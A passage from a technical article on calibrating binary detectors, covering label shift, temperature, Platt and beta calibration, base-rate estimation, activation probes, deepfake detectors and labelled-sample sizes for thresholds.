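A threshold set to give a 1% false-positive rate keeps that rate without correction, because the scores of negatives haven't changed. The same is true of a conformal threshold computed from legitimate emails alone, like the one Bista and colleagues used. Precision still falls with the base rate. For the earlier detector that catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless messages, precision drops from 0.99 at a base rate of 50% to 0.48 at 1%. But if a rule flags the top 100 messages each day, its cutoff changes with the traffic, and so do its error rates.

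When the base rate changes, a threshold may no longer minimize expected cost, even if its error rates stay the same. In the three-logit phishing example, the base rate was 8.8% and a miss cost nine times as much as a false alarm, so the detector flagged the two highest-scoring groups. If the base rate falls to 1%, the corrected probabilities for those groups drop from 0.60 and 0.20 to 0.136 and 0.026, and only the first is still above the cost-based threshold of 0.1. Per 1,000 messages, keeping the old cutoff would cost about as much as 138 false alarms, and raising it would cost about as much as 72. A cutoff that an operator found by searching old labelled data would go out of date in the same way.

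The AUROC also stays the same under label shift. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) uses this as a test, since a change in AUROC means that something besides the base rate has changed. This seems to have happened when Van Calster and Vickers applied a testicular-cancer model from Norway to patients in Indiana, because the AUROC fell along with the share of benign cases. Adjusting for the new base rate would therefore probably not have been enough, although the original AUROC may have been too high because it was based on only 150 Norwegian patients.

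### Where the correction fits in each map

In beta calibration and Platt scaling on logits, the correction simply changes the intercept c. Temperature scaling has no parameter for it.

Refitting the temperature on labelled data from the new population may not help at all. For the earlier detector with normally distributed logits, a logit of 4 means an 88% chance of being positive at a base rate of 50% but only a 7% chance at 1%. The best-fitting temperature is 2 at both base rates, so temperature scaling would still report 88% at the lower one. The base rate doesn't affect the fitted temperature because the fit makes the average of z · (p − Y) zero, and in a symmetric detector that average is the same among positives as among negatives.

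The operator can still add the constant after temperature scaling. This gives Platt scaling on logits, with an intercept computed from the two base rates instead of fitted. The adjustment is correct only if the temperature-scaled probabilities were calibrated at the old base rate.

### Estimating the new base rate without labels

The operator often doesn't know the new base rate, but under label shift the unlabelled scores contain information about it. The simplest method starts from the share of inputs that the detector flags. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, describes how to correct that share using the error rates measured on old labelled data:

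estimated base rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate).

If the two rates are 90% and 1% and the detector flags 1.89% of new messages, the estimate is 0.0089/0.89 = 1%. This method doesn't require calibrated probabilities, but the two rates must be far apart. Llama Prompt Guard 2's rates at a threshold of 0.5 (6.8% and 10.0%) are so close that an error of half a percentage point in the flagged share would move the estimate by about 16 percentage points.

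A second method uses all the probabilities. Marco Saerens and colleagues published it in 2002 as an application of expectation maximisation (EM), a general procedure for fitting models with missing data:

1. Take the old base rate as the first guess.
2. Correct every new input's probability from the old base rate to the guess.
3. Average the corrected probabilities and use the result as the next guess.
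4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

In *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) proved that the maximum-likelihood estimate computed by EM approaches the true base rate as unlabelled data accumulate, if the detector is calibrated and its scores carry some information about the class. For a detector with only two possible outputs, they found that the error grows with both the miscalibration and the size of the shift. For example, if a detector is right 90% of the time in each class but always reports 0.99 or 0.01, and the base rate falls from 50% to 1%, the estimated base rate will be 10%.

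Temperature scaling can cause a much larger error. In the three-logit example, the temperature-scaled probabilities average 18.7%, although only 8.8% of the messages are phishing. Running EM on the same 1,000 messages, with 8.8% as the old base rate, gives an estimated new base rate of 44%, even though the data have not changed. The excess probability raises the first estimate, and each later round raises it further.

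### Temperature scaling with an added intercept

Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar found this problem in image classifiers (*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, 2019). They added a fitted constant for each class to temperature scaling and called the result bias-corrected temperature scaling. With two classes, it is the same as Platt scaling on logits.

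One of their tests used photographs of retinas in five grades, from healthy to severe diabetic eye disease. Healthy eyes made up 73% of the original data, and Alexandari and colleagues changed that to 50% or 90%. They calibrated on 1,500 photographs, estimated the new class proportions with EM, and corrected the predictions. EM needs the old class proportions as a starting point, and they tried two sources for these: the average calibrated probabilities and the actual labels. The table gives the median change in accuracy, in percentage points:

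| Calibration | 50% healthy, from probabilities | 50% healthy, from labels | 90% healthy, from probabilities | 90% healthy, from labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2.2 | −3.4 | +1.6 | +1.1 |
| Temperature scaling | +2.7 | −65.3 | +2.1 | −91.8 |
| Bias-corrected | +4.6 | +4.6 | +3.7 | +3.7 |

With temperature scaling, taking EM's starting class proportions from the labels made the predictions much worse, although labels seem the natural source. Alexandari and colleagues proved that when the data have not changed, EM returns its starting proportions only if they equal the average predicted probabilities. The bias-corrected method makes these averages match the label proportions on the calibration set, so either can be used.

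Starting EM from the average probability prevents the false alarm but doesn't correct the probabilities. In the three-logit example, EM would now start at 18.7% and correctly estimate no change. But if phishing rose to 30% of messages, EM would estimate 43% from the temperature-scaled probabilities and 30% from the beta-calibrated ones.

Later work supports adding the constants. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with 2,500 calibration images. Under a severe shift, the mean squared error of EM's estimated class ratios was 0.0095 with temperature scaling and 0.0032 with the bias-corrected version. Under a mild shift the gap was much smaller, 0.0014 against 0.0012. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, temperature scaling made the severe-shift estimates slightly worse than no calibration. Both studies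 also found that without the added constants, methods based on error rates usually beat EM under severe shifts.

These tests all had at least five classes. The explanation should also apply to a binary detector, since the missing constant is the same, but the size of the benefit may differ.

Zhang and colleagues also warn that correcting for an extreme shift raised accuracy but lowered the average true-positive rate across classes. They take this as a sign that current correction methods are unreliable, but the drop may instead come from treating all errors as equally serious. A binary detector corrected to a 1% base rate flags very little at a threshold of 0.5, which is right if misses and false alarms are equally serious. If misses are more serious, the operator should lower the threshold and keep the correction.

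### When the inputs themselves change

New kinds of attack can score lower than old ones, and harmless messages on a new topic can score higher, as the hard benign prompts in Shire and Kim's tests did. The share of positives at a given score then changes by an amount that depends on the score.

Suppose 80 phishing messages of a new kind are added to the three-logit example, all with a logit of −4. Among messages with that logit, the share of phishing rises from 1% to 10%, which adds 2.4 to the correct log-odds. The correct log-odds for the other two groups stay the same, so adding a constant to every logit that is large enough to correct the lowest group would make the others badly wrong.

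Estimating the base rate from unlabelled scores would make the probabilities less accurate. The true rate has risen from 8.8% to 15.6%, but the share of messages at a logit of 4 has fallen slightly, from 10% to 9.3%. The formula based on error rates therefore gives an estimate of 7.6%, and the operator would lower the probabilities instead of raising them.

### Probes for high-stakes conversations

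Activation probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built probes that use one layer of Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. They trained the probes on about 8,000 synthetic examples written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes, mental-health posts and records of tool use. GPT-4o also labelled the test data, and a manual check of a sample mostly confirmed its labels.

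The probes ranked the new conversations well, with an average AUROC of about 0.92, but their probabilities were less reliable. On most datasets, the share of high-stakes conversations was higher than the probes' scores, so the probes underestimated the stakes. A change in the base rate probably wasn't the cause, because GPT-4o wrote the training situations in high- and low-stakes pairs, and half of each test set was high-stakes.

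Calibration was worst on the mental-health posts and on MTS Dialog, a set of medical conversations. MTS Dialog had only 86 test examples, so its calibration curve may be mostly noise. The mental-health set had 540, and the probes also ranked those posts less accurately than most of the language models did. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that the probes hadn't properly learned what "high-stakes" means there. A single threshold such as 0.5 would therefore have had different consequences on different datasets.

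McKenzie and colleagues partly avoided the problem by using ranks. They had a larger model check the conversations with scores closest to the median instead of those closest to 0.5. This makes sense when half the conversations are high-stakes. If only 1% were, the median conversation would be harmless, and checking the conversations around it would waste most of the effort.

### Deepfake detectors and unfamiliar generators

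In *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, Biswas (2026) measured how calibration changes when detectors are applied to unfamiliar fakes. The study used three detectors trained on face swaps: two convolutional networks (Xception and EfficientNet-B4) and a vision transformer. It tested them on images from up to 21 generators, some of which swap faces while others animate a face or generate an entirely new one. The 61 combinations of detector and generator had AUROCs from 0.43 to 0.99.

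The worse a detector ranked a generator's images, the worse its raw calibration was. The correlation between AUROC and ECE was −0.98 for each convolutional network and −0.95 for the transformer. Biswas then fitted a calibration map for Xception on six face-swap generators that it handled fairly well, and applied the same map to all 21. These are four of the results:

| Generator | AUROC | ECE, raw | ECE, map from the six generators | ECE, map fitted to this generator |
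|---|---|---|---|---|
| blendface (one of the six) | 0.943 | 0.081 | 0.040 | 0.017 |
| ddim | 0.766 | 0.197 | 0.180 | 0.018 |
| DiT | 0.521 | 0.475 | 0.432 | 0.015 |
| pixart | 0.433 | 0.580 | 0.514 | 0.024 |

The transferred map worked well on familiar generators and barely helped on the others. Its average ECE was 0.033 where AUROC was above 0.85 and 0.451 where it was below 0.60. Ovadia and colleagues showed in 2019 that calibration generally gets worse when data change, and Biswas adds a way to predict where this will happen.

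Part of the near-perfect correlation is almost automatic. About 83% of the test images were fake, and the average score fell along with AUROC. When a detector gives unfamiliar fakes the low scores it normally gives real images, it ranks images less accurately and its average score drops further below 83%. But the correlation remained strong when Biswas rebalanced the data to half real and half fake.

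Biswas also tested whether a constant correction would be enough, by fitting an intercept to each generator's labels and keeping the slope at one. The average ECE was still 0.21 where AUROC was below 0.60, compared with 0.05 where it was above 0.85.

A full calibration map fitted to each generator's labels reduced ECE to between 0.008 and 0.060 in all 61 combinations. The calibrated detector still isn't useful on pixart or DiT, where an AUROC near 0.5 makes it little more than a base-rate predictor. On these generators, a threshold set by rank may keep its false-positive rate if the real images haven't changed, but it will catch few of the fakes.

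### Do simpler maps transfer better?

Temperature scaling can be safer than a map with more constants when the data are likely to change, because the extra constants could fit details of the calibration set that don't hold elsewhere. For example, if an operator calibrates the symmetric detector at a base rate of 1% and the base rate then rises to 50%, Platt scaling gives a logit of 4 a probability of 7%, while temperature scaling fitted to the same data gives the correct probability of 88%. But that temperature was badly wrong at the 1% base rate, and Platt scaling is easy to correct if the operator knows the new base rate.

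The experiments show little sign that simpler maps transfer better. In the deepfake study, isotonic regression transferred about as badly as Platt scaling and beta calibration, which are far less flexible, and the three methods' ECEs were within 0.01 of each other on each generator. Biswas didn't test temperature scaling.

Moreo compared calibration methods on language models that classify reviews as positive or negative. Each test started with reviews from the original source, such as IMDb, and gradually replaced them with reviews from another, such as Yelp. None of four methods designed for changing data had a better average rank than ordinary Platt scaling fitted to the original source. One of the four, LasCal, fits a single temperature, but it is designed for label shift, a change in the proportions of the classes. Every source had equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so LasCal's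 rank is weak evidence about ordinary temperature scaling.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* that a temperature fitted on one dataset often fails on another, and suggest that a single number may be too restrictive. A direct comparison of temperature scaling and beta calibration on binary detectors whose inputs have changed is still missing, so preferring temperature scaling for how it handles such changes is a guess.

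### Warning signs in unlabelled data

Under label shift, the new scores are a mixture of the old positive and old negative scores, so the share of new inputs in any score range should fall between the shares of old positives and old negatives in that range. In the three-logit example, 22.7% of phishing messages and 8.8% of harmless ones have a logit of 0. If 30% of new messages have that logit, no base rate can explain it, and the inputs must have changed. An estimate below 0 or above 1 from the formula based on error rates is a similar warning. With small batches, either result could also be due to chance.

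Passing this check proves little. The 80 new phishing messages in the earlier example would hardly change its result, because the detector scores them like ordinary harmless messages. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) gives a method for estimating calibration error on unlabelled data, but the method also assumes label shift, so it could miss the same attack.

Biswas looked for signals that don't rely on this assumption. The most consistent was the average entropy of the detector's probabilities, which is highest when they are near 0.5. For Xception, the transferred calibration map had an ECE above 0.1 on 14 of the 21 generators, and entropy separated those from the rest with an AUROC of 0.99. Higher entropy went with worse ranking for all three detectors, but the correlation was weaker for EfficientNet-B4 (−0.38) than for Xception (−0.84) or the transformer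 (−0.95).

Measuring how far the scores have moved from those on familiar data was less dependable. Biswas used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A larger distance was associated with better ranking for Xception but worse ranking for the other two detectors, so an alarm tuned on Xception would tend to flag the wrong generators when used with the others.

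Entropy can't detect confident mistakes. A wave of attacks that score close to zero, like those Llama Prompt Guard 2 missed, would lower the average entropy and make the detector look more reliable. An operator who monitors only unlabelled scores also needs to label some unflagged inputs, because the scores alone won't reveal these attacks.

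## How much labelled data is needed, and how can calibration be checked?

Temperature scaling needs fewer labels than beta calibration, but the difference probably matters only with a few hundred labels or fewer. Checking a calibration map near the detection threshold can take more labels than fitting the map.

### How many constants a calibration set can support

Each fitted constant partly fits the noise in the calibration set. In large samples, fitting k constants to n labelled inputs raises the log loss on new inputs by about k/(2n), compared with the best map of the same type. An extra constant is therefore worth fitting only if it can lower the log loss by more than 1/(2n).

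In the three-logit phishing example, the best possible temperature leaves a calibration error of 0.095 in log loss, the best Platt map leaves 0.0023, and the best beta map leaves none. Adding the cost of fitting gives these expected errors on new messages:

| Labelled messages | Expected phishing | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling on logits | Beta calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 0.100 | 0.012 | 0.015 |
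| 200 | 18 | 0.097 | 0.0073 | 0.0075 |
| 1,000 | 88 | 0.095 | 0.0033 | 0.0015 |

Beta calibration starts to outperform Platt scaling at a little over 200 messages, while temperature scaling performs much worse than both at every size. The approximation is rough in the first row, where the fit depends on about nine phishing messages.

Most real detectors are less lopsided. On the TabArena collection, beta calibration lowered log loss by 0.0020 more than temperature scaling did. Fitting its two extra constants on n labels adds about 1/n to log loss, so an advantage of 0.0020 would outweigh that increase above roughly 500 labels. The true break-even point would be somewhat lower, because fitting error has already reduced the measured advantage. But the benchmark's uncertainty is much larger than 0.0020, so this is only a rough guide.

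Kull and colleagues looked for an effect of sample size in their 2017 experiments, which didn't include temperature scaling. Their 41 datasets had between 96 and 101,500 examples, and each calibration fit for the smallest dataset used only about 26 examples. For each of seven classifiers, they correlated dataset size with each method's rank on log loss, so a negative correlation means a method ranks better on larger datasets. Isotonic regression had correlations between −0.46 and −0.56 for four classifiers and close to zero for the rest. The correlations for beta calibration ranged from −0.27 to 0.19, and those for Platt scaling on logits from 0 to 0.32.

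With 41 datasets, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.31 to be significant at the 5% level, so the only clear pattern is that isotonic regression benefits from more data. The positive values for Platt scaling on logits could mean that a simpler map loses its advantage as data accumulate, or just that other methods drop in rank as isotonic regression rises. Kull and colleagues conclude that beta calibration works well regardless of dataset size.

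### Why positives and nearby labels count for more

When positives are rare, the precision of a fit depends mostly on how many of them there are. The standard error of a group's log-odds is about

√(1/positives + 1/negatives).

In the three-logit example, 8 of the 800 messages at the lowest logit are phishing, which gives a standard error of 0.355 in the log-odds. The 95% range for the share of phishing runs from about 0.5% to 2%. Adding 7,200 harmless messages would only reduce the standard error to 0.354.

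An operator can find positives faster by labelling more high-scoring inputs. Selecting inputs by score doesn't change the share of positives at each score, so the fit is still valid if the calibration map has the right shape. But adding known attacks from an archive raises the base rate in the calibration set, so the intercept then needs the correction for label shift.

Labels near the threshold matter most, because a decision depends on which side of the threshold the true probability lies. Labels elsewhere help only if the calibration formula has the right shape. If it doesn't, they can make the fit near the threshold worse, as the 800 low-scoring messages did when they dominated the temperature fit.

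### Sample sizes for a threshold

To show with 95% confidence that a threshold's false-positive rate is below 1%, an operator needs about 300 independent labelled negatives with no false alarms. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of no false alarms in n negatives would be 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 299. If there is one false alarm, the operator needs 473 negatives. For a target of 0.1%, the operator needs about 3,000 negatives with no false alarms.

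The same calculation applies to a threshold placed just above the highest score among 299 negatives. Its true false-positive rate exceeds 1% only if none of the 299 came from the highest-scoring 1% of negatives, which has a 5% chance of happening. A conformal threshold, by contrast, meets its target rate only on average over calibration sets.

To show that a detector catches more than 90% of positives, an operator needs to test it on 29 positives and see no misses. If 1% of inputs are positive, finding those 29 would mean labelling about 2,900 random inputs.

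Estimating a probability near the threshold takes more labels. If 60 of 100 inputs with scores in that range are positive, the Wilson interval, a standard 95% interval for a proportion, runs from 0.50 to 0.69. That is precise enough if the cost-based threshold is 0.3 or 0.8, but not if it is 0.55. Narrowing the interval to about ±0.05 would take around 370 labels, all from the same range of scores. With 10 positives in 100, the interval runs from 0.055 to 0.174, so the operator couldn't tell whether to flag these inputs at a threshold of 0.1.

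### A guarantee that one-to-one maps can't have

No amount of data can guarantee that temperature scaling, Platt scaling or beta calibration will work for every detector and every distribution of inputs. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, proved this for all one-to-one calibration maps. The guarantee they rule out has these conditions:

- The calibration examples and the new input are independent draws from the same distribution, and the detector's training used other data.
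- With probability at least 1 − α, the calibrated probability of the new input is within εₙ of the true share of positives among inputs with that probability. The chance covers both the draw of the n calibration examples and the draw of the new input.
- This holds for every detector, every distribution and every n, for some fixed α below 0.5, and εₙ shrinks to zero as n grows.

All three maps are one-to-one under the usual limits on their constants, which keep them strictly increasing.

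The proof starts from the fact that a one-to-one map doesn't change which inputs share a score. The guarantee would therefore also provide a confidence interval, of width 2εₙ, for the true share of positives at each raw score. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) had found a lower limit on the width of such intervals when they describe individual inputs that never repeat, and this limit doesn't depend on sample size. Gupta and colleagues extended the result to scores. If a detector's possible scores include a whole interval, there is a distribution in which no score repeats and the average width is at least 0.5 − α. With α = 0.1, 2εₙ must be at least 0.4, so εₙ can't go below 0.2.

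Each score then comes with at most one label. A detector for which half the inputs at every score are positive would produce the same kind of data as one for which inputs with the same score always share a label, but that label varies erratically from score to score. The theorem therefore means that the accuracy of these maps depends on an assumption about how the share of positives changes with the score. It is no reason to avoid them, because real detectors probably don't behave erratically.

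Binning isn't one-to-one, and Gupta and colleagues prove a guarantee for it. With B bins, N labels in a given bin and V the variance of those labels, the bin's observed share is within

√(2V · ln(3B/α) / N) + 3 · ln(3B/α) / N

of the true share, for all bins at once, with probability at least 1 − α. For ten bins, α = 0.1 and an observed share of 60%, the margin is 0.34 with 100 labels in the bin and 0.07 with 1,000. Ten bins of that size would take 10,000 labels.

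This formula assumes that the operator fixes the number of labels in advance. Someone who keeps labelling until the estimate looks precise needs a margin that holds at every sample size. Gupta and colleagues provide one, which in this example widens the margin from 0.07 to about 0.18, although they describe the increase as small.

### Guarantees when labels are related

In image segmentation, a few images supply millions of pixel labels, but neighbouring pixels tend to have the same label. In November 2026, Viti and Holler extended the binning guarantee to this case. Their bound treats images as independent and gets wider the more one pixel's label affects the probabilities of others. Its marginal form covers the probability given to a typical pixel, and its conditional form simultaneously covers every probability the calibrator can output.

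The guarantee requires two further assumptions. Once a pixel's own calibrated probability is known, the probabilities of other pixels must add no information about its label, and a given probability must mean the same thing everywhere in the image. A check of the first assumption was inconclusive, because neighbouring pixels made little difference in photographs of pets but seemed to matter in breast ultrasound images. Viti and Holler also had to use a neural network to estimate the dependence between pixels, so the bound is approximate in practice.

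The guarantee doesn't apply to temperature scaling or beta calibration, but Viti and Holler tested both on nine datasets. On the marginal measure, beta calibration did about as well as isotonic regression and Platt scaling on most datasets, while temperature scaling did poorly on several, possibly because it has no intercept. On the conditional measure, only binning kept the error below 0.1 with more than 90% probability.

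The conditional comparison is unfair to smooth maps because it takes the largest gap between any pixel's probability and the share of positives in that pixel's bin. If a perfectly calibrated map gave probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7 within one bin, with an average of 0.5, the measured error would be 0.2. Binning avoids this penalty because it gives all pixels in a bin the same probability.

Binning also made some segmentations worse. With 30 bins, it lowered the Dice score (the F1 score computed over pixels) by 14.2% on thyroid ultrasound images. Beta calibration lowered it by at most 0.9% on any dataset.

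Emails from one phishing campaign are correlated, like pixels from one image. Suppose 100 labelled emails come from ten campaigns of ten emails each, and the labels within a campaign have a correlation of 0.5. The 100 emails then contain about as much information as 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 18 independent emails.

### Why a low ECE can mislead

The number of bins can bias ECE in either direction. With wide bins, scores that are too high cancel scores that are too low, so ECE underestimates the error of a smooth map. With narrow bins, each bin has few labels, and random gaps between the average score and the observed share of positives add up because ECE ignores their sign. A perfectly calibrated detector with evenly spread scores would have an ECE of about 0.07 on 200 labels in ten bins, and about 0.007 on 20,000. Plaud and colleagues cite an error bound that is lowest when the number of bins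 grows with the cube root of the number of labels. As a rough guide, that means six bins for 200 labels and ten for 1,000.

ECE also averages over scores that can be far from the decision threshold. Suppose 99% of inputs score close to zero and are almost never positive, while the other 1% score 0.5 but only 10% of them are positive. The ECE is only 0.004, but the scores near a threshold of 0.5 are too high by 40 percentage points.

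Smooth ECE (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) replaces the bins with kernel smoothing, a weighted average that gives nearby scores more weight. This avoids hard bin edges but still averages over all scores. Berta and colleagues note that no estimator of calibration error is widely accepted as satisfactory.

### Comparing maps on held-out data

An operator who only needs to choose between calibration maps can compare their held-out log loss or Brier score instead of estimating calibration error. One-to-one maps of the same detector's scores differ in these losses only because their calibration errors differ. Both losses also penalise the information lost when binning merges different scores, which ECE doesn't measure.

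The comparison should be paired, by subtracting one map's loss from the other's for each test input and averaging the differences. On 1,000 new messages like those in the three-logit example, temperature scaling's log loss would be 0.095 higher than beta calibration's, with a standard error of 0.015. The difference between Platt scaling and beta calibration would be 0.0023, with a standard error of 0.0022. That difference would reach two standard errors with about 3,600 test messages.

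In Plaud and colleagues' formula, the Brier score weights the decision cost equally at every threshold, while log loss weights it about 25 times as heavily at 0.01 as at 0.5. An operator could instead weight only plausible thresholds, such as those from 0.05 to 0.2. Putting all the weight on one threshold gives the average decision cost there, which is the most relevant measure if the threshold is fixed. However, the comparison between two calibration maps then depends only on the inputs that one flags and the other doesn't, which may be very few.

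A separate check shows whether the chosen map is accurate near the threshold. For a threshold of 0.1, the operator could take all test inputs with calibrated probabilities from 0.05 to 0.2. Suppose there are 300, their average probability is 0.11, and 51 of them (17%) are positive. The Wilson interval for the positive rate is 0.13 to 0.22, which lies above 0.11, so the map underestimates the risk in this range. A wider window would contain more labels, but errors in opposite directions could then cancel, as they do in ECE.

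### The beta calibration test

Kull and colleagues' test of whether a detector needs calibration measures the area between the fitted beta map and the identity:

A = ∫₀¹ |μ(s) − s| ds,

where μ(s) is the calibrated probability for a raw score s. Noise makes the area positive even when the detector is calibrated.

Kull and colleagues simulated calibrated detectors to find how large the area gets by chance. They spaced n scores evenly between 0 and 1, made each label positive with probability equal to its score, fitted beta calibration and recorded the area. Over many repetitions, the areas closely followed a gamma distribution with shape 4.84 and scale 1/√(91n). For n = 1,000, 5% of areas exceed about 0.03. The beta map in the three-logit example has an area of about 0.28.

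In the experiments, the p-value usefully indicated whether calibration would help. Beta calibration lowered log loss only slightly more than half the time when the p-value was above 0.135, and more often as the p-value fell.

Evenly spaced scores are a poor model for a detector of rare events. If nearly all scores are low, few data points constrain the upper part of the map, so the area varies more than in the simulation and the test can reject a calibrated detector. Simulating labels for the detector's actual scores would fix this, but the simulation would have to be repeated for each dataset. The test can also miss errors that no beta map can represent. With very large samples, it can detect errors too small to matter. At n = 100,000, an area of 0.003 is significant.

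### Calibrating a detector that hides its scores

Some services return only a yes-or-no answer but let the user change the threshold. Plaud and colleagues (September 2026) show that one answer per labelled example is enough to evaluate such a detector and fit a temperature.

Users can sometimes add a constant to the logit of one answer when a language model answers "yes" or "no". If the model always picks the more likely answer, adding −ln(t/(1 − t)) to the logit of "yes" makes it answer "yes" exactly when its score is at least t. For t = 0.1, the constant is 2.20.

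To estimate the Brier score, the evaluator draws a new t between 0 and 1 for each example. A harmless message that scores at least t adds 2t, a phishing message that scores below t adds 2(1 − t), and a correct answer adds nothing. For a harmless message with score s, the average over all t is

∫₀ˢ 2t dt = s²,

which is its exact squared error. The random thresholds add noise, but with 1,000 examples the standard error from this source is at most 0.018. Log loss is noisier when the detector makes confident mistakes, and drawing more thresholds near 0 and 1 reduces the problem.

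T can also be fitted by minimising a similar estimate of log loss. The simplest version of this estimate goes to zero as T grows, whatever the data, so minimising it can give a temperature that is too high. Plaud and colleagues correct this by measuring each loss relative to the loss from always predicting 0.5. They tested the method on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 1,024 calibration questions from each of two benchmarks. It achieved over 98% of the improvement in log loss that ordinary temperature scaling gave with visible scores. Reconstructing the hidden logits through repeated queries needed five or six queries per example to match this.

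Plaud and colleagues haven't proved that the fitted temperature approaches the best one as the amount of data grows. Their construction also works for other smooth increasing maps, so an operator could use it to fit beta calibration. Estimating calibration error is harder. According to their error bounds, reducing the estimate's mean squared error tenfold takes about 32 times as many examples with visible scores and 316 times as many with one-bit answers.

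The operator can apply the fitted temperature without seeing any scores. A calibrated probability of at least 0.1 requires a raw logit of at least −2.20 · T. With T = 2, adding 4.39 to the logit of "yes" therefore makes the model flag exactly the inputs whose calibrated probability is at least 0.1.

### A short procedure

1. Split the labelled data into a fitting set and a checking set. Keep related inputs, such as emails from one campaign, in the same set.
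2. Within the fitting set, use cross-validation to estimate the log loss of the raw scores and of the three nested maps: temperature scaling, Platt scaling on logits and beta calibration.
3. Pick the map with the lowest held-out loss. If a map with fewer constants is within about one standard error of it in a paired comparison, use the simpler map.
4. Refit the chosen map on the whole fitting set and set the threshold.
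5. On the checking set, compare the average probability with the share of positives in a window around the threshold, and count the false alarms among all negatives. If the interval for the window is too wide to support the decision, label more inputs with scores in that range.
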